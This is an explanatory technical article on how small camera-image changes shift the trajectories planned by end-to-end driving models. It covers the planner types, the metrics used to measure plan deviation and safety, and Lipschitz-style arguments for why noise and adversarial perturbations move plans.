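# How small changes in camera images alter the planned trajectories of end-to-end driving models

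## What is an end-to-end driving model, and what counts as a mild visual perturbation?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Its main input is usually a set of camera images, and its output is usually a planned trajectory, a list of positions (waypoints) that the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Some models output steering and speed commands directly instead.

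Older self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will move, and plan a path around them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that errors pass from one module to the next and grow. An end-to-end model is trained as a whole, which removes the hand-designed interfaces between modules. But they say such a model is hard for engineers to inspect and performs poorly in conditions that are rare in its training data.

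The second weakness matters because camera images of the same road never repeat exactly. Sensor noise, thin haze or a low sun can alter most of the pixels in an image without changing how the car should drive. Trajectory fragility is a large change in the planned trajectory caused by an image change that should not affect the correct plan. Most papers discuss it under the term "planning robustness".

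### One frame, from camera to steering wheel

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving model from a group in Tübingen that uses three cameras, one facing forward and one turned 60 degrees to each side. Software crops each picture to remove the distorted edges and joins the three into a strip 704 pixels wide and 160 high, which covers 132 degrees of the view ahead.

An image encoder, here a convolutional network, condenses the strip into a coarse grid of 22 by 5 cells, roughly one for every patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, that the network learned to compute because they help it reproduce good driving. A second encoder does the same for the points from a laser scanner, after the software places them on a map of the ground measuring 32 by 32 metres. At several stages the two encoders exchange information through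 attention, a mechanism that lets a feature in one place draw on features anywhere else, so a distant traffic light can influence how the network treats a car crossing nearby.

The model then reduces everything to 512 numbers by averaging and adding. A small recurrent network uses these numbers to produce four waypoints in sequence, computing the step from the car's current position to the first waypoint, then from each waypoint to the next. The waypoints are coordinates on a flat ground plane with the car at the origin. The model learns by imitation. An expert drives many routes, and training adjusts the model until its waypoints are close to the expert's.

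A controller steers the car and adjusts its speed to follow the waypoints. TransFuser uses PID control, a standard feedback rule that corrects in proportion to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. In the version that *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) describes, one PID controller sets the steering and another sets the throttle and brake.

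Newer models make more use of bird's-eye-view features, which form a grid over the ground around the car, with a list of learned numbers at each spot. These features represent the content of the camera images in the same coordinates the planner uses to draw a path. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) introduced TransFuser v6, which encodes its camera and laser data as bird's-eye-view tokens, each a vector for one part of the scene. Learned query vectors collect the information relevant to the path from these tokens, and a decoder uses it to produce the plan. The model also receives the car's speed and a few target points along the route, and an image perturbation doesn't change these inputs.

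### Four kinds of planner

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, write the whole computation as

$$\tau = f(\Phi(I), s),$$

where $I$ stands for the camera images, $\Phi$ for the image encoder, $s$ for other inputs such as the car's speed, and $\tau$ for the planned trajectory. The remaining symbol, $f$, is the planning head, and planners differ mostly there.

A **regression planner**, such as the current TransFuser v6, outputs only one path. The design is simple, but it works poorly when two different paths are both right. If some drivers in the training data pass a parked van on the left and others wait behind it, a network trained to minimise its average distance to all their paths can output a path in between.

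A **diffusion planner** starts from rough trajectories and refines them. Training adds random noise to the trajectory coordinates (not the camera image), and the network learns to remove it using the image features. DiffusionDrive starts with 20 typical trajectories from its training data, adds a limited amount of noise, then refines them in two steps. It has a successor, DiffusionDriveV2, but *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) still uses the original as one of two base planners.

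A **candidate-scoring planner** scores every trajectory in a set and outputs the one with the best score. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds its set by combining 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 trajectories; earlier planners of this kind had about 8,000. Scoring them all in full would take too much computation, so SparseDriveV2 first scores paths and speed profiles separately, then combines the best few of each and scores the combinations. It takes its features directly from the camera images, without an explicit bird's-eye-view grid.

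A **driving VLA** (vision-language-action model) is built around a large image-and-text model and can return a written explanation along with the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super*, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. To plan a trajectory, it takes four successive frames from each of six cameras and returns 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second up to 6.4 seconds ahead. It also returns a "Chain-of-Causation" trace, which is text that links the driving decision to something in the scene, such as a braking car in the same lane.

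These labels overlap. Alpamayo 2 Super produces its path with a diffusion decoder, and Hu and colleagues list VLAs that regress a path, select one from a set or write out the action as text. DiffusionDrive ends by scoring its 20 refined trajectories and keeping the best. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) therefore treat it and the GTRS family of candidate-scoring planners as one design, in which the planner extracts features from images, uses them to score each candidate, and selects the one with the highest score. This grouping is probably more useful for studying image perturbations, since a perturbation can change which candidate the planner selects when scores are close.

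### Recorded roads and simulated ones

In an open-loop test, the model receives images from recorded driving and outputs a plan. Evaluators compare the plan with what the human driver did or check it against the recorded traffic. The plan does not affect the next image. NVIDIA gives the example of a lane change, after which the car in the next lane continues along its recorded track without reacting.

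In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planned trajectory, renders the view from its new position and feeds that view back to the model. One bad plan can therefore put the car in a position from which the next plan is worse. Other road users may also react to the car if the simulator models their behaviour.

Four names recur in this research:

- nuScenes is a dataset of real drives with images from six cameras around the car, and researchers use it mainly for open-loop tests.
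- NAVSIM is a benchmark of real driving scenes, chosen to leave out trivial stretches such as standing still, that scores a planned trajectory of four seconds.
- CARLA is an open simulator of urban driving that supports closed-loop tests.
- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 short routes of about 150 metres each.

NAVSIM is hard to classify as open-loop or closed-loop. A simulated controller drives the car along the plan, so *FPD-Drive* (2026) calls the setting "pseudo-closed-loop". But the other vehicles follow their recorded motion and, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the planner does not replan during the four-second simulation. The first version of NAVSIM is therefore an open-loop test if judged by what the model receives next. The second version adds a stage with synthetic views from nearby starting positions and gives most weight to those close to where the first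 plan ended, which brings it somewhat closer to closed-loop testing.

### Three sources of image change

Corruptions are image disturbances, such as noise, blur, fog or wrong exposure, that are not designed to mislead the model. The usual measure of noise is its standard deviation, σ, in grey levels, the brightness steps from 0 to 255 in an ordinary digital image. Gaussian noise with σ = 10 shifts about two thirds of pixel values by less than 10 levels. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests σ at 10, 30, 50 and 70, a range it describes as running from typical sensor noise to an image amplified heavily in the dark. It also multiplies brightness by 0.4 to simulate a tunnel entrance or 1.6 to simulate sun glare, and adds synthetic fog at two densities, with visibility of about 500 and 100 metres.

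Benchmarks more often use a severity scale from 1 to 5. nuScenes-C, which *GraphWorld* (2026) uses, applies 27 types of corruption to the nuScenes validation images at five preset levels each. The levels are set separately for each type, so noise and fog at severity 3 are not necessarily equally hard. Results from different levels are also hard to compare, and recent papers often report only the highest level. For example, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for noise, fog, snow and brightness at severity 5.

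Changes of appearance alter the look of a whole scene, for example from noon to dusk or from dry to snowy. Wang and colleagues describe a scene by its appearance $A$ and its geometry $G$, and split the probability of meeting it into two factors:

$$P(A, G) = P(A \mid G)\,P(G).$$

Rainy recordings from another city differ from the training data in both weather and streets, so either could cause a failure. The navdream benchmark keeps the geometry and the expert's path fixed and changes only the appearance. An image-generating model repaints 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, light dust and dappled light. The styles have names but no adjustable strength. Two of them, digital noise and motion blur, would count as corruptions in other benchmarks.

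An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody computes to make a particular model fail. In the strongest setting the attacker has the model's weights and can work out how each pixel affects the plan. The limit on the attack is the perturbation budget, ε: if $\delta$ is the change to the image, then

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so no pixel value may move by more than ε. Bouzidi and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or 8 grey levels out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. That is less than it may sound next to ordinary noise. At σ = 10, the weakest noise in *Lost in Fog*, some 42% of pixel values move by more than 8 levels. Adversarial changes get their force from their pattern, and their size in grey levels says little about the harm they do.

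### When is a change mild?

The literature has no agreed threshold for a mild perturbation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call noise of σ = 10 mild and σ = 70 severe. *PriorEye* (2026) calls fingerprints and handprints on the lens mild, though a handprint in the wrong place could hide a pedestrian. A limit on the change in grey levels would not be an adequate definition, since darkening an entire image changes many pixels by a large amount but may not affect how the car should drive, while erasing one small red light affects it greatly.

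A better criterion is whether a visual perturbation changes the correct plan. It is mild if a human driver would still see the same scene in the altered image and drive the same way. Light sensor noise and modest exposure changes are mild by this criterion. Severity-5 noise, the highest level on its scale, is not, because a careful driver with that view would probably slow down. Dense fog is not mild at high speed either. At 108 km/h a car covers 100 metres in 3.3 seconds, so if visibility is 100 metres, about half of a 6.4-second plan covers road that the cameras cannot show. Such fog may also be outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

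Weather and darkness are the hard cases because they can change the correct plan without changing the road layout. Nguyen and colleagues designed the expert program that TransFuser v6 learns from to drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, since poor visibility gives the model less information. In navdream, the reference path stays the same when the scene changes to heavy snow, and a planner that slows down for the snow can lose points for progress, though slowing down might be right on a real road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that appropriate caution could explain part of a moderate rise in error under degraded images in their own data. A change in the plan is therefore clear evidence of fragility only when the perturbation is mild in the sense above.

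Adversarial perturbations within a small budget easily meet the criterion, because the driver would hardly notice them. Some readers still object to calling them mild, since the attacker has searched through a huge number of possible changes for one that does damage. Priyadershi and Frtunikj exclude them from their study, partly on the grounds that fog and glare occur on routine drives whereas gradient-based attacks "remain largely confined to academic settings". That is a fair reason if the aim is to estimate how often a car will run into trouble. It is a weaker reason if the aim is to find out whether a harmful change exists within a given budget, because random noise is a poor way to search for one.

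## How is the movement of a plan measured?

To test trajectory fragility, researchers give a model the same scene twice, once in the original images and once in altered ones. This produces two planned trajectories, which can also be compared with the human driver's recorded path. Researchers either measure the distances between these paths or score each plan for safety and progress. Distances and scores often lead to different conclusions, and distances are easy to misread because papers report them in different units.

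### Distances between paths

Let $p_t$ be the recorded driver's position at waypoint $t$, $\hat p_t$ the position the model plans from the original images, and $\tilde p_t$ the position it plans from the altered ones. The plan has $T$ waypoints, and double bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. The average displacement error of the clean plan is

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert ,$$

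and the final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last waypoint:

$$\mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert .$$

For the perturbed plan, $\tilde p_t$ replaces $\hat p_t$. Errors usually grow with time, so an ADE over NAVSIM's 4 seconds is not comparable with one over 6.4 seconds.

ADE and FDE both measure distance from the human driver. The clean-to-perturbed deviation compares the model's two plans with each other:

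$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t, \qquad d_t = \lVert \tilde p_t - \hat p_t\rVert .$$

Over a test set of $N$ scenes, the share of plans that move further than a threshold $\theta$ is

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[D_i > \theta],$$

where $D_i$ is the deviation in scene $i$ and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

A model's deviation means little unless its performance on unaltered images is reported with it. A network that ignores the cameras and uses only the car's speed and past motion has a deviation of exactly zero under any image change. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, cites a network of this kind that reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, where about 75% of the scenes are trivial straight driving. On NAVSIM's harder scenes, a similar "blind" network scores 65.6 out of 100, compared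 with 84.0 for TransFuser.

### Metres per waypoint

Priyadershi and Frtunikj use a different formula for the deviation. They take the norm of the whole difference between the two trajectories, which squares the shift at every waypoint, adds the squares and takes the root:

$$L = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^2} = \sqrt{T}\; d_{\mathrm{rms}} .$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square shift per waypoint, a kind of average that gives large shifts more weight and is never smaller than the plain average. Their model plans 64 waypoints, so $\sqrt{T} = 8$. Dividing by 8 converts their 5 m threshold for a large deviation to a root-mean-square shift of 0.625 m per waypoint. Their headline figure of 21.8 m, the mean for plans whose written explanation changed along with the image, becomes about 2.7 m per waypoint.

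Both figures carry the unit "m", so a reader could easily take 21.8 m as the typical distance between the two plans. The numbers in the paper's tables make that reading impossible. At each waypoint the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \tilde p_t - \hat p_t\rVert \le \lVert \tilde p_t - p_t\rVert + \lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert ,$$

and averaging over waypoints and scenes shows that the mean shift per waypoint cannot exceed the clean ADE plus the perturbed ADE. The clean ADE is 2.00 m and the perturbed ADE averages 2.10 m over the eight conditions, which puts the limit at about 4.1 m. The mean deviation over all 15,968 pairs of plans, weighted from the two groups in the paper, is about 10.2 m. As a mean shift per waypoint this is more than twice the limit. As a whole-trajectory norm it is a shift of about 1.3 m per waypoint, which fits. This check is a derivation from the published tables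 and not a calculation that Priyadershi and Frtunikj make themselves.

The way deviation is measured affects one of the paper's safety arguments, that a deviation above 5 m is "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". If the gap between the plans grows steadily from zero at the car to its largest value at the last waypoint, a norm of 5 m corresponds to a final gap of about 1.1 m, less than a third of a 3.5 m lane. That could bring a wheel onto the lane marking, but it would not take the car across several lanes.

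The gap may come entirely from a difference in speed. If the perturbed plan follows the same line, driving 0.6 km/h slower for 6.4 seconds is enough to reach the 5 m threshold. The remark is more plausible for the larger deviations, because under the same assumption a norm of 21.8 m means 4.7 m at the last waypoint, which is more than one lane if all of it is sideways. But the share of plans above 5 m does not estimate how many would leave their lane.

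The norm also depends on how densely a model places its waypoints. A NAVSIM planner typically outputs eight, so the same shift of 0.625 m per waypoint would give a norm of only 1.8 m. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ removes this effect, but the planning horizons still differ. It would help more if papers reported sideways and lengthwise deviation separately, since a half-metre deviation is serious if it is sideways next to a kerb but rarely matters if it is lengthwise on an open road.

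### Why the mean ADE can stay flat

The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit, so the deviation lies between two values:

$$\left|\mathrm{ADE}_{\text{perturbed}} - \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{clean}}\right| \le D \le \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{perturbed}} + \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{clean}} .$$

The change in average displacement error (ADE) gives only the minimum distance that the plan has moved on average. If the clean plan runs 1 m to the left of the recorded path and the perturbed plan runs 1 m to the right, both have an ADE of 1 m. The change in ADE is then zero, although the plan has moved 2 m.

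Averaging over scenes can also hide changes in the plans. If an image change brings some plans 1 m closer to the human path and pushes an equal number 1 m further away, the mean ADE does not change. The mean can also obscure a few bad failures among many harmless scenes. A rise of 0.3 m could come from every plan getting 0.3 m worse, or from 5% of plans getting 6 m worse, which is probably far more dangerous. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that darkening the images raised their model's ADE by a statistically insignificant 0.05 m, while 51.7% of the plans moved beyond the 5 m norm.

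This is the main reason to report the share of plans beyond a threshold, as they do. They argue that rare but large deviations can matter more for safety than the mean, and that seems right, since good plans in other scenes don't undo a crash in one. But their threshold is a poor marker of the tail. Half of all plans exceed it, and it amounts to 0.625 m per waypoint, so the share mostly counts moderate movements.

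A better threshold would have a physical meaning. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of space on each side, so the share of plans that shift sideways by more than 0.8 m is the share that could cross a lane marking from a centred position. With a single threshold, a plan just beyond it counts the same as one ten times as far out, so it helps to also report the median and a high percentile of the shifts. Measuring small shares precisely also takes many scenes. With 1,996 scenes, a measured share of 1% rests on about 20 plans and has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.4 percentage points.

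### The PDM Score

No distance between paths tells an evaluator whether the car would hit something. The PDM Score (PDMS) takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same function to rank its own candidate paths. After NAVSIM's four-second simulation of the plan, the benchmark computes

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12} .$$

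*NAVSIM* defines the terms as follows.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. The check covers the car's whole outline, as *PlanWAM* (2026) specifies, so one corner over the edge is enough to fail.
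- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route, divided by an estimate of the furthest it could safely have gone. The rule-based planner supplies this estimate with access to the true positions of everything in the scene. EP lies between 0 and 1.
- TTC (time to collision) starts at 1 and drops to 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would collide within a set time.
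- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

The numbers 5, 5 and 2 are weights, and 12 is their sum. NC and DAC multiply the whole expression, so a zero in either one makes the score zero. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Consider a plan with EP = 0.9 and all other terms equal to 1. Its score is

$$\frac{5(0.9)+5+2}{12} = \frac{11.5}{12} \approx 0.958 .$$

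Suppose this plan follows the recorded path along a straight, empty two-lane road, with 0.8 m between the car's right side and the edge of the road. If an image change makes the plan drift to the left, reaching 2 m at the last of its eight waypoints, the ADE rises from zero to 1.1 m. The score can stay at 0.958 because the car is still on the road, has covered the same distance along the route and has hit nothing. If the plan instead drifts to the right and reaches only 1 m, the ADE is half as large, at 0.56 m, but the car's side is beyond the edge, so DAC is 0, which makes the score 0 as well.

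So a larger movement can leave the safety score unchanged while a smaller one lowers it sharply. The two measures can also differ widely when the model brakes for no reason. At 36 km/h the car would cover 40 m in four seconds. If an image change makes the model plan a smooth slowdown that covers half that distance, the plan ends 20 m short of the clean one. That is a very large displacement, yet EP falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the score only to 0.77. The score may also understate the danger here, because the benchmark does not penalize the car when another vehicle hits it from behind.

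PDMS is insensitive to movement until the plan crosses one of the metric's limits. A plan that passes 2 m from the kerb can score the same as one that passes 2 cm from it. Ang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive-WAM*, found that different plans for the same scene often tie, with many scores near the maximum. An unchanged PDMS under noise is therefore no evidence that the plan did not move. A study of trajectory fragility has to report both the deviation, which measures how far the plan moved, and the score, which shows whether the movement broke a rule. Priyadershi and Frtunikj could not check for broken rules because their open-loop setup does not allow them to compute collision or off-road rates.

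### What an average PDMS hides

The benchmark computes PDMS for each scene and then averages the scores. *PlanWAM* notes that applying the formula to the averaged terms may not reproduce the published score. On NAVSIM's test set, TransFuser averages 97.7 for NC, 92.8 for DAC, 79.2 for EP, 92.8 for TTC and 100 for comfort. The formula gives 80.1 for these averages, but the published score is 84.0. The scene-by-scene score is higher because failures tend to occur together. A plan that hits a car usually fails on time to collision too, but loses its points only once.

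Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. The human driver scores 94.8, falling short of 100 almost entirely because of an EP of 87.5, and *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.9 for a planner with a single front camera. Since most plans pass, a fall in the average under perturbation comes largely from scenes that drop to zero. If 2% of plans drop from 95 to 0 and nothing else changes, the average falls by only 1.9 points, even though one plan in fifty now involves a collision or leaves the road.

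Gains in some scenes can also hide large losses in others when scores are averaged. Ang and colleagues read out plans at several depths of the same network and compared them scene by scene. Plans from the 15th block scored at least 50 points higher than plans from the 30th in about 599 scenes, and at least 50 points lower in about 422. The averages, 90.6 and 85.8, don't show how many scenes differed this much in each direction. Their experiment did not perturb the images, but gains and losses can cancel in the same way between clean and perturbed plans. Counting the scenes that go from a passing score to zero would avoid this problem.

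### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM replaces PDMS with the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it for one scene in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16} .$$

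Driving direction compliance (DDC) penalises driving against traffic, and traffic light compliance (TLC) penalises running a red light. Lane keeping (LK) becomes 0 if the car stays too far from the lane's centre line for too long. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the benchmark switches this term off at intersections. History comfort (HC) tests whether the plan continues the car's recent motion smoothly. Extended comfort (EC) compares the plans from successive frames and becomes 0 if their accelerations or jerks differ too much.

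With the new terms, the leftward drift from the example can lower the score. The original plan scores 15.5/16, or 0.969, when every new term is 1. If the drift lasts long enough to fail lane keeping, the score is 0.844, and entering the oncoming lane can lower it further through DDC. Image noise could also affect extended comfort, because it differs from frame to frame and could make successive plans jump even when each one is safe by itself.

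Before combining the terms, the benchmark sets a term to 1 if the human driver broke that term's rule in the same scene. A plan that briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, as the human did, is therefore not penalized. A perturbed plan that breaks the same rule for no good reason would not be penalized either.

The full test combines two stages. It multiplies the score $s_1$ for the plan from the real images by a weighted average of the scores $s_2^{\,i}$ for the plans from the synthetic views:

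$$s = s_1\sum_i w_i\, s_2^{\,i} .$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and depend on where the first plan ended. An image change that moves this endpoint therefore also changes the weight of each follow-up scene, so the clean and perturbed scores are not fully comparable. Published scores can also differ in how they are computed. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the human filter, and some papers report a single-stage EPDMS that leaves out the synthetic views.

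Cao and colleagues compared the measures with closed-loop driving scores for 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator. ADE had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation between planners, compared with 70% for a single stage. This is good evidence for ranking planners by such scores instead of ADE. However, the planners received true object positions and maps instead of camera images, and the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort. Because the study compared different planners, it also doesn't show that a drop in one planner's score under noise predicts worse driving by that planner.

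### CARLA's driving score

In a closed-loop test the car moves, so evaluators can score the drive itself. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score of route $i$ as

$$\mathrm{DS}_i = R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j} .$$

$R_i$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. The overall score is the average of $\mathrm{DS}_i$ over all routes, with a maximum of 100.

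Older results use another penalty. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacks the camera images of driving models in CARLA and follows Leaderboard 1.0, which multiplies the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 | Coefficient $c_j$ in 2.1 | Effect of one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | × 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | × 0.59 |
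| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | × 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | × 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | × 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount in both versions, but the scores diverge as infractions accumulate. A car that finishes its route after five collisions with vehicles scores 7.8 under the old rule and 22.2 under the new one. CARLA changed the rule in March 2025 because participants had learned to end a run early. The old rule multiplies penalties, so if a car commits infractions at a steady rate, its score eventually falls as it drives on, and stopping partway can give a higher score than finishing. Under the new rule, completing more of the route at the same infraction rate always raises the score. A severe perturbation can cause many infractions in one drive, so a percentage drop in driving score is hard to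 interpret without knowing which version was used.

When the car leaves the road, PDMS gives the whole scene a zero, while CARLA's driving score only excludes the progress made off the road. The driving score may therefore barely drop if the car leaves the road briefly, hits nothing and returns. Bench2Drive adds a stricter measure, the success rate, which *DriveDPO* (2025) defines as the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation.

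Sahu and colleagues also record the car's distance from the lane centre at every step, a closed-loop counterpart to the distances between plans. After the first few moments, a perturbed car is in a different place from the unperturbed one and its camera records a different scene, so comparing their plans waypoint by waypoint no longer isolates the effect of the image change. The lane centre still gives both drives a common reference.

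## Why can a small change in the image move the plan far?

How far a small image change moves the plan depends partly on how the planner produces its output. A regression planner computes its waypoints as a continuous function of the image, so the plan shifts without jumping, though a small change can still move it far. A candidate-scoring planner picks the highest-scoring path from a set, so its output can stay the same under one disturbance and switch to a different path under a slightly stronger one.

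### The limit on a regression planner

Let $f$ be the whole network from image $I$ to trajectory, with the car's speed and other inputs held fixed. The network has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every image and every change $\delta$,

$$\lVert f(I+\delta) - f(I)\rVert \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, an image change $\delta$ moves the plan by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. Here pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the largest change to any of them. With $L = 20$ m, a change of 8/255 can move the plan by at most 0.63 m. With $L = 2{,}000$ m, the limit is 63 m, which allows almost any change to the plan.

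Deep networks tend to have large constants because they consist of many layers in sequence, and each layer can enlarge the differences it receives. If layer $i$ has the constant $L_i$, then

$$L \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n .$$

If each of 50 layers can enlarge a difference by up to 20%, together they can enlarge it by at most a factor of about 9,100. The network's true constant is usually smaller, because the change that one layer enlarges most is rarely the one the next layer does. But ordinary training does nothing to keep the product of the layers' factors low, since it only rewards good output on the training images. Bouzidi and colleagues write that an encoder's constant grows exponentially with depth unless the design constrains it. They rely on earlier work for this claim and do not estimate the constant for any planner they attack.

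Small changes to many pixels can also add up to a large change in the plan. In a toy model, the sideways position of the last waypoint is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of equal size $a$ but different signs. Someone who knows the signs can change every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, which shifts the waypoint by $n\varepsilon a$. Random noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of it cancels and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon a$. DiffusionDrive's input is 256 by 1,024 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 786,432, and in this model the deliberate change shifts the waypoint about 887 times as far as noise of the same strength.

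Real networks are not linear and their weights are not equal, which makes the ratio smaller. For small changes, though, a linear approximation is reasonable:

$$f(I+\delta) - f(I) \approx J\delta ,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ holds the sensitivity of every waypoint coordinate to every pixel. The plan moves far only if $\delta$ lines up with a direction that $J$ stretches strongly. Sensor noise has no connection with $J$, so nearly all of it points elsewhere. Fog and darkening change neighbouring pixels together and do not cancel in the same way, but a model that has trained on varied daylight has probably learned features that respond weakly to overall brightness.

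A control experiment by Bouzidi and colleagues supports the idea that the direction of an image change matters more than its size. They pasted patches of random texture onto nearby vehicles in the camera image, with no limit on how much a pixel could change. In half of NAVSIM's test recordings, the average PDMS of four planners fell by at most 0.5%. This evidence is indirect, since none of the four is a regression planner and PDMS can miss movements of the plan. Still, a large $L$ only permits a large movement, and most disturbances do not produce one.

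### Five stages that end in a choice

DiffusionDrive and the three GTRS planners share a chain of five stages, which Bouzidi and colleagues describe as follows:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into bird's-eye-view features $Z$.
2. The planner lists a fixed set of candidate trajectories, 20 in DiffusionDrive and between 4,096 and 16,384 in the GTRS planners.
3. One or more learned scoring heads use $Z$ to compute a score $\ell_v$ for each candidate $v$.
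4. The planner selects the candidate with the highest score.
5. No geometric or physical safety check follows.

Two of the GTRS planners have separate heads for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision. These heads estimate safety from the same image features as the rest of the planner, so they are not an independent check. An image change that makes a bad path look attractive can also make it look safe. DiffusionDrive uses the image features to refine its candidate paths as well as to rank them, so an image change can alter both their shape and their order.

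Suppose a planner follows whichever candidate path scores highest. Path A follows the lane and scores 0.80, while path B runs 1.5 m to its left and scores 0.74. If an image change raises B's score relative to A's by 0.05, A still leads by 0.01 and the plan does not move. If the relative shift is 0.07, B leads by 0.01 and the plan moves 1.5 m. A shift of 0.20 would move it no further unless a third path took the lead. Only the relative shift matters, so haze that lowers both scores by 0.30 has no effect. Close to a tie, an arbitrarily small image change can move the plan 1.5 m, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for the whole planner.

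A Lipschitz argument can still give a condition for the switch. Let $m$ be A's lead, $\Delta Z$ the change in the features, and $L_\phi$ the constant of the scoring head. Each score moves by at most $L_\phi\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$. The most that can happen is that A loses this amount and B gains it, so a switch requires

$$2L_\phi\lVert\Delta Z\rVert > m .$$

A perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the features by at most $L_{\mathcal E}\,\varepsilon$, where $L_{\mathcal E}$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. A switch is therefore possible only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $m/(2L_\phi L_{\mathcal E})$.

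Bouzidi and colleagues state the condition as sufficient for a switch, but their proof only shows that it is necessary. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move but does not guarantee that they move that far, or in opposite directions. For the same reason, their inequality for the budget is reversed, giving a maximum where the argument supports a minimum. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) gives the correct version for planners that rank actions by their predicted outcomes. If the best action's cost is lower than every other action's by more than the largest possible changes to the two costs combined, it remains the best action.

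The appendix to the DERAIL paper (DERAIL is the name of Bouzidi and colleagues' attack) combines encoder and decoder in one bound:

$$\lVert \tau_{\text{adv}} - \tau_{\text{clean}}\rVert \le \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal D}\, L_{\mathcal E}\,\varepsilon .$$

For the GTRS planners, the decoder's amplification $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal D}$ equals $2L_\phi d_{\max}/m_{\min}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the distance from the selected path to the farthest dangerous candidate and $m_{\min}$ is the smallest margin by which the selected path outscores a dangerous candidate. The bound grows as dangerous candidates score closer to the selected path or lie farther from it on the road.

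In DiffusionDrive, amplification comes from the refinement steps. The disturbed features add an error at each step, and each later step can enlarge the errors already there. According to the appendix, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but DiffusionDrive takes only two, so an error can compound only once. The formula also covers only the refinement of a single trajectory, not the final choice among the 20 trajectories, so switching to a different one could move the plan further than the formula allows.

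Even a correct upper bound on how far the plan moves would be weak evidence of fragility, because a plan that moves 6 cm also satisfies a limit of 60 m. Bouzidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their bound that the chain does not dampen image changes on the way to the plan.

### Are the score margins really small?

This explanation depends on safe candidate trajectories scoring only slightly higher than unsafe ones. The DERAIL paper calls these margins "often small" but does not report any. Its evidence is that the attacks succeed, but they would also succeed against wide margins if they shifted the scores enough. The size of a margin also means little by itself, because dividing all of a planner's scores by ten would make every margin ten times smaller without changing any choice. A useful measurement would compare each margin with the shift that a given disturbance causes, which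 requires the scores of all candidates for both the clean and the altered image.

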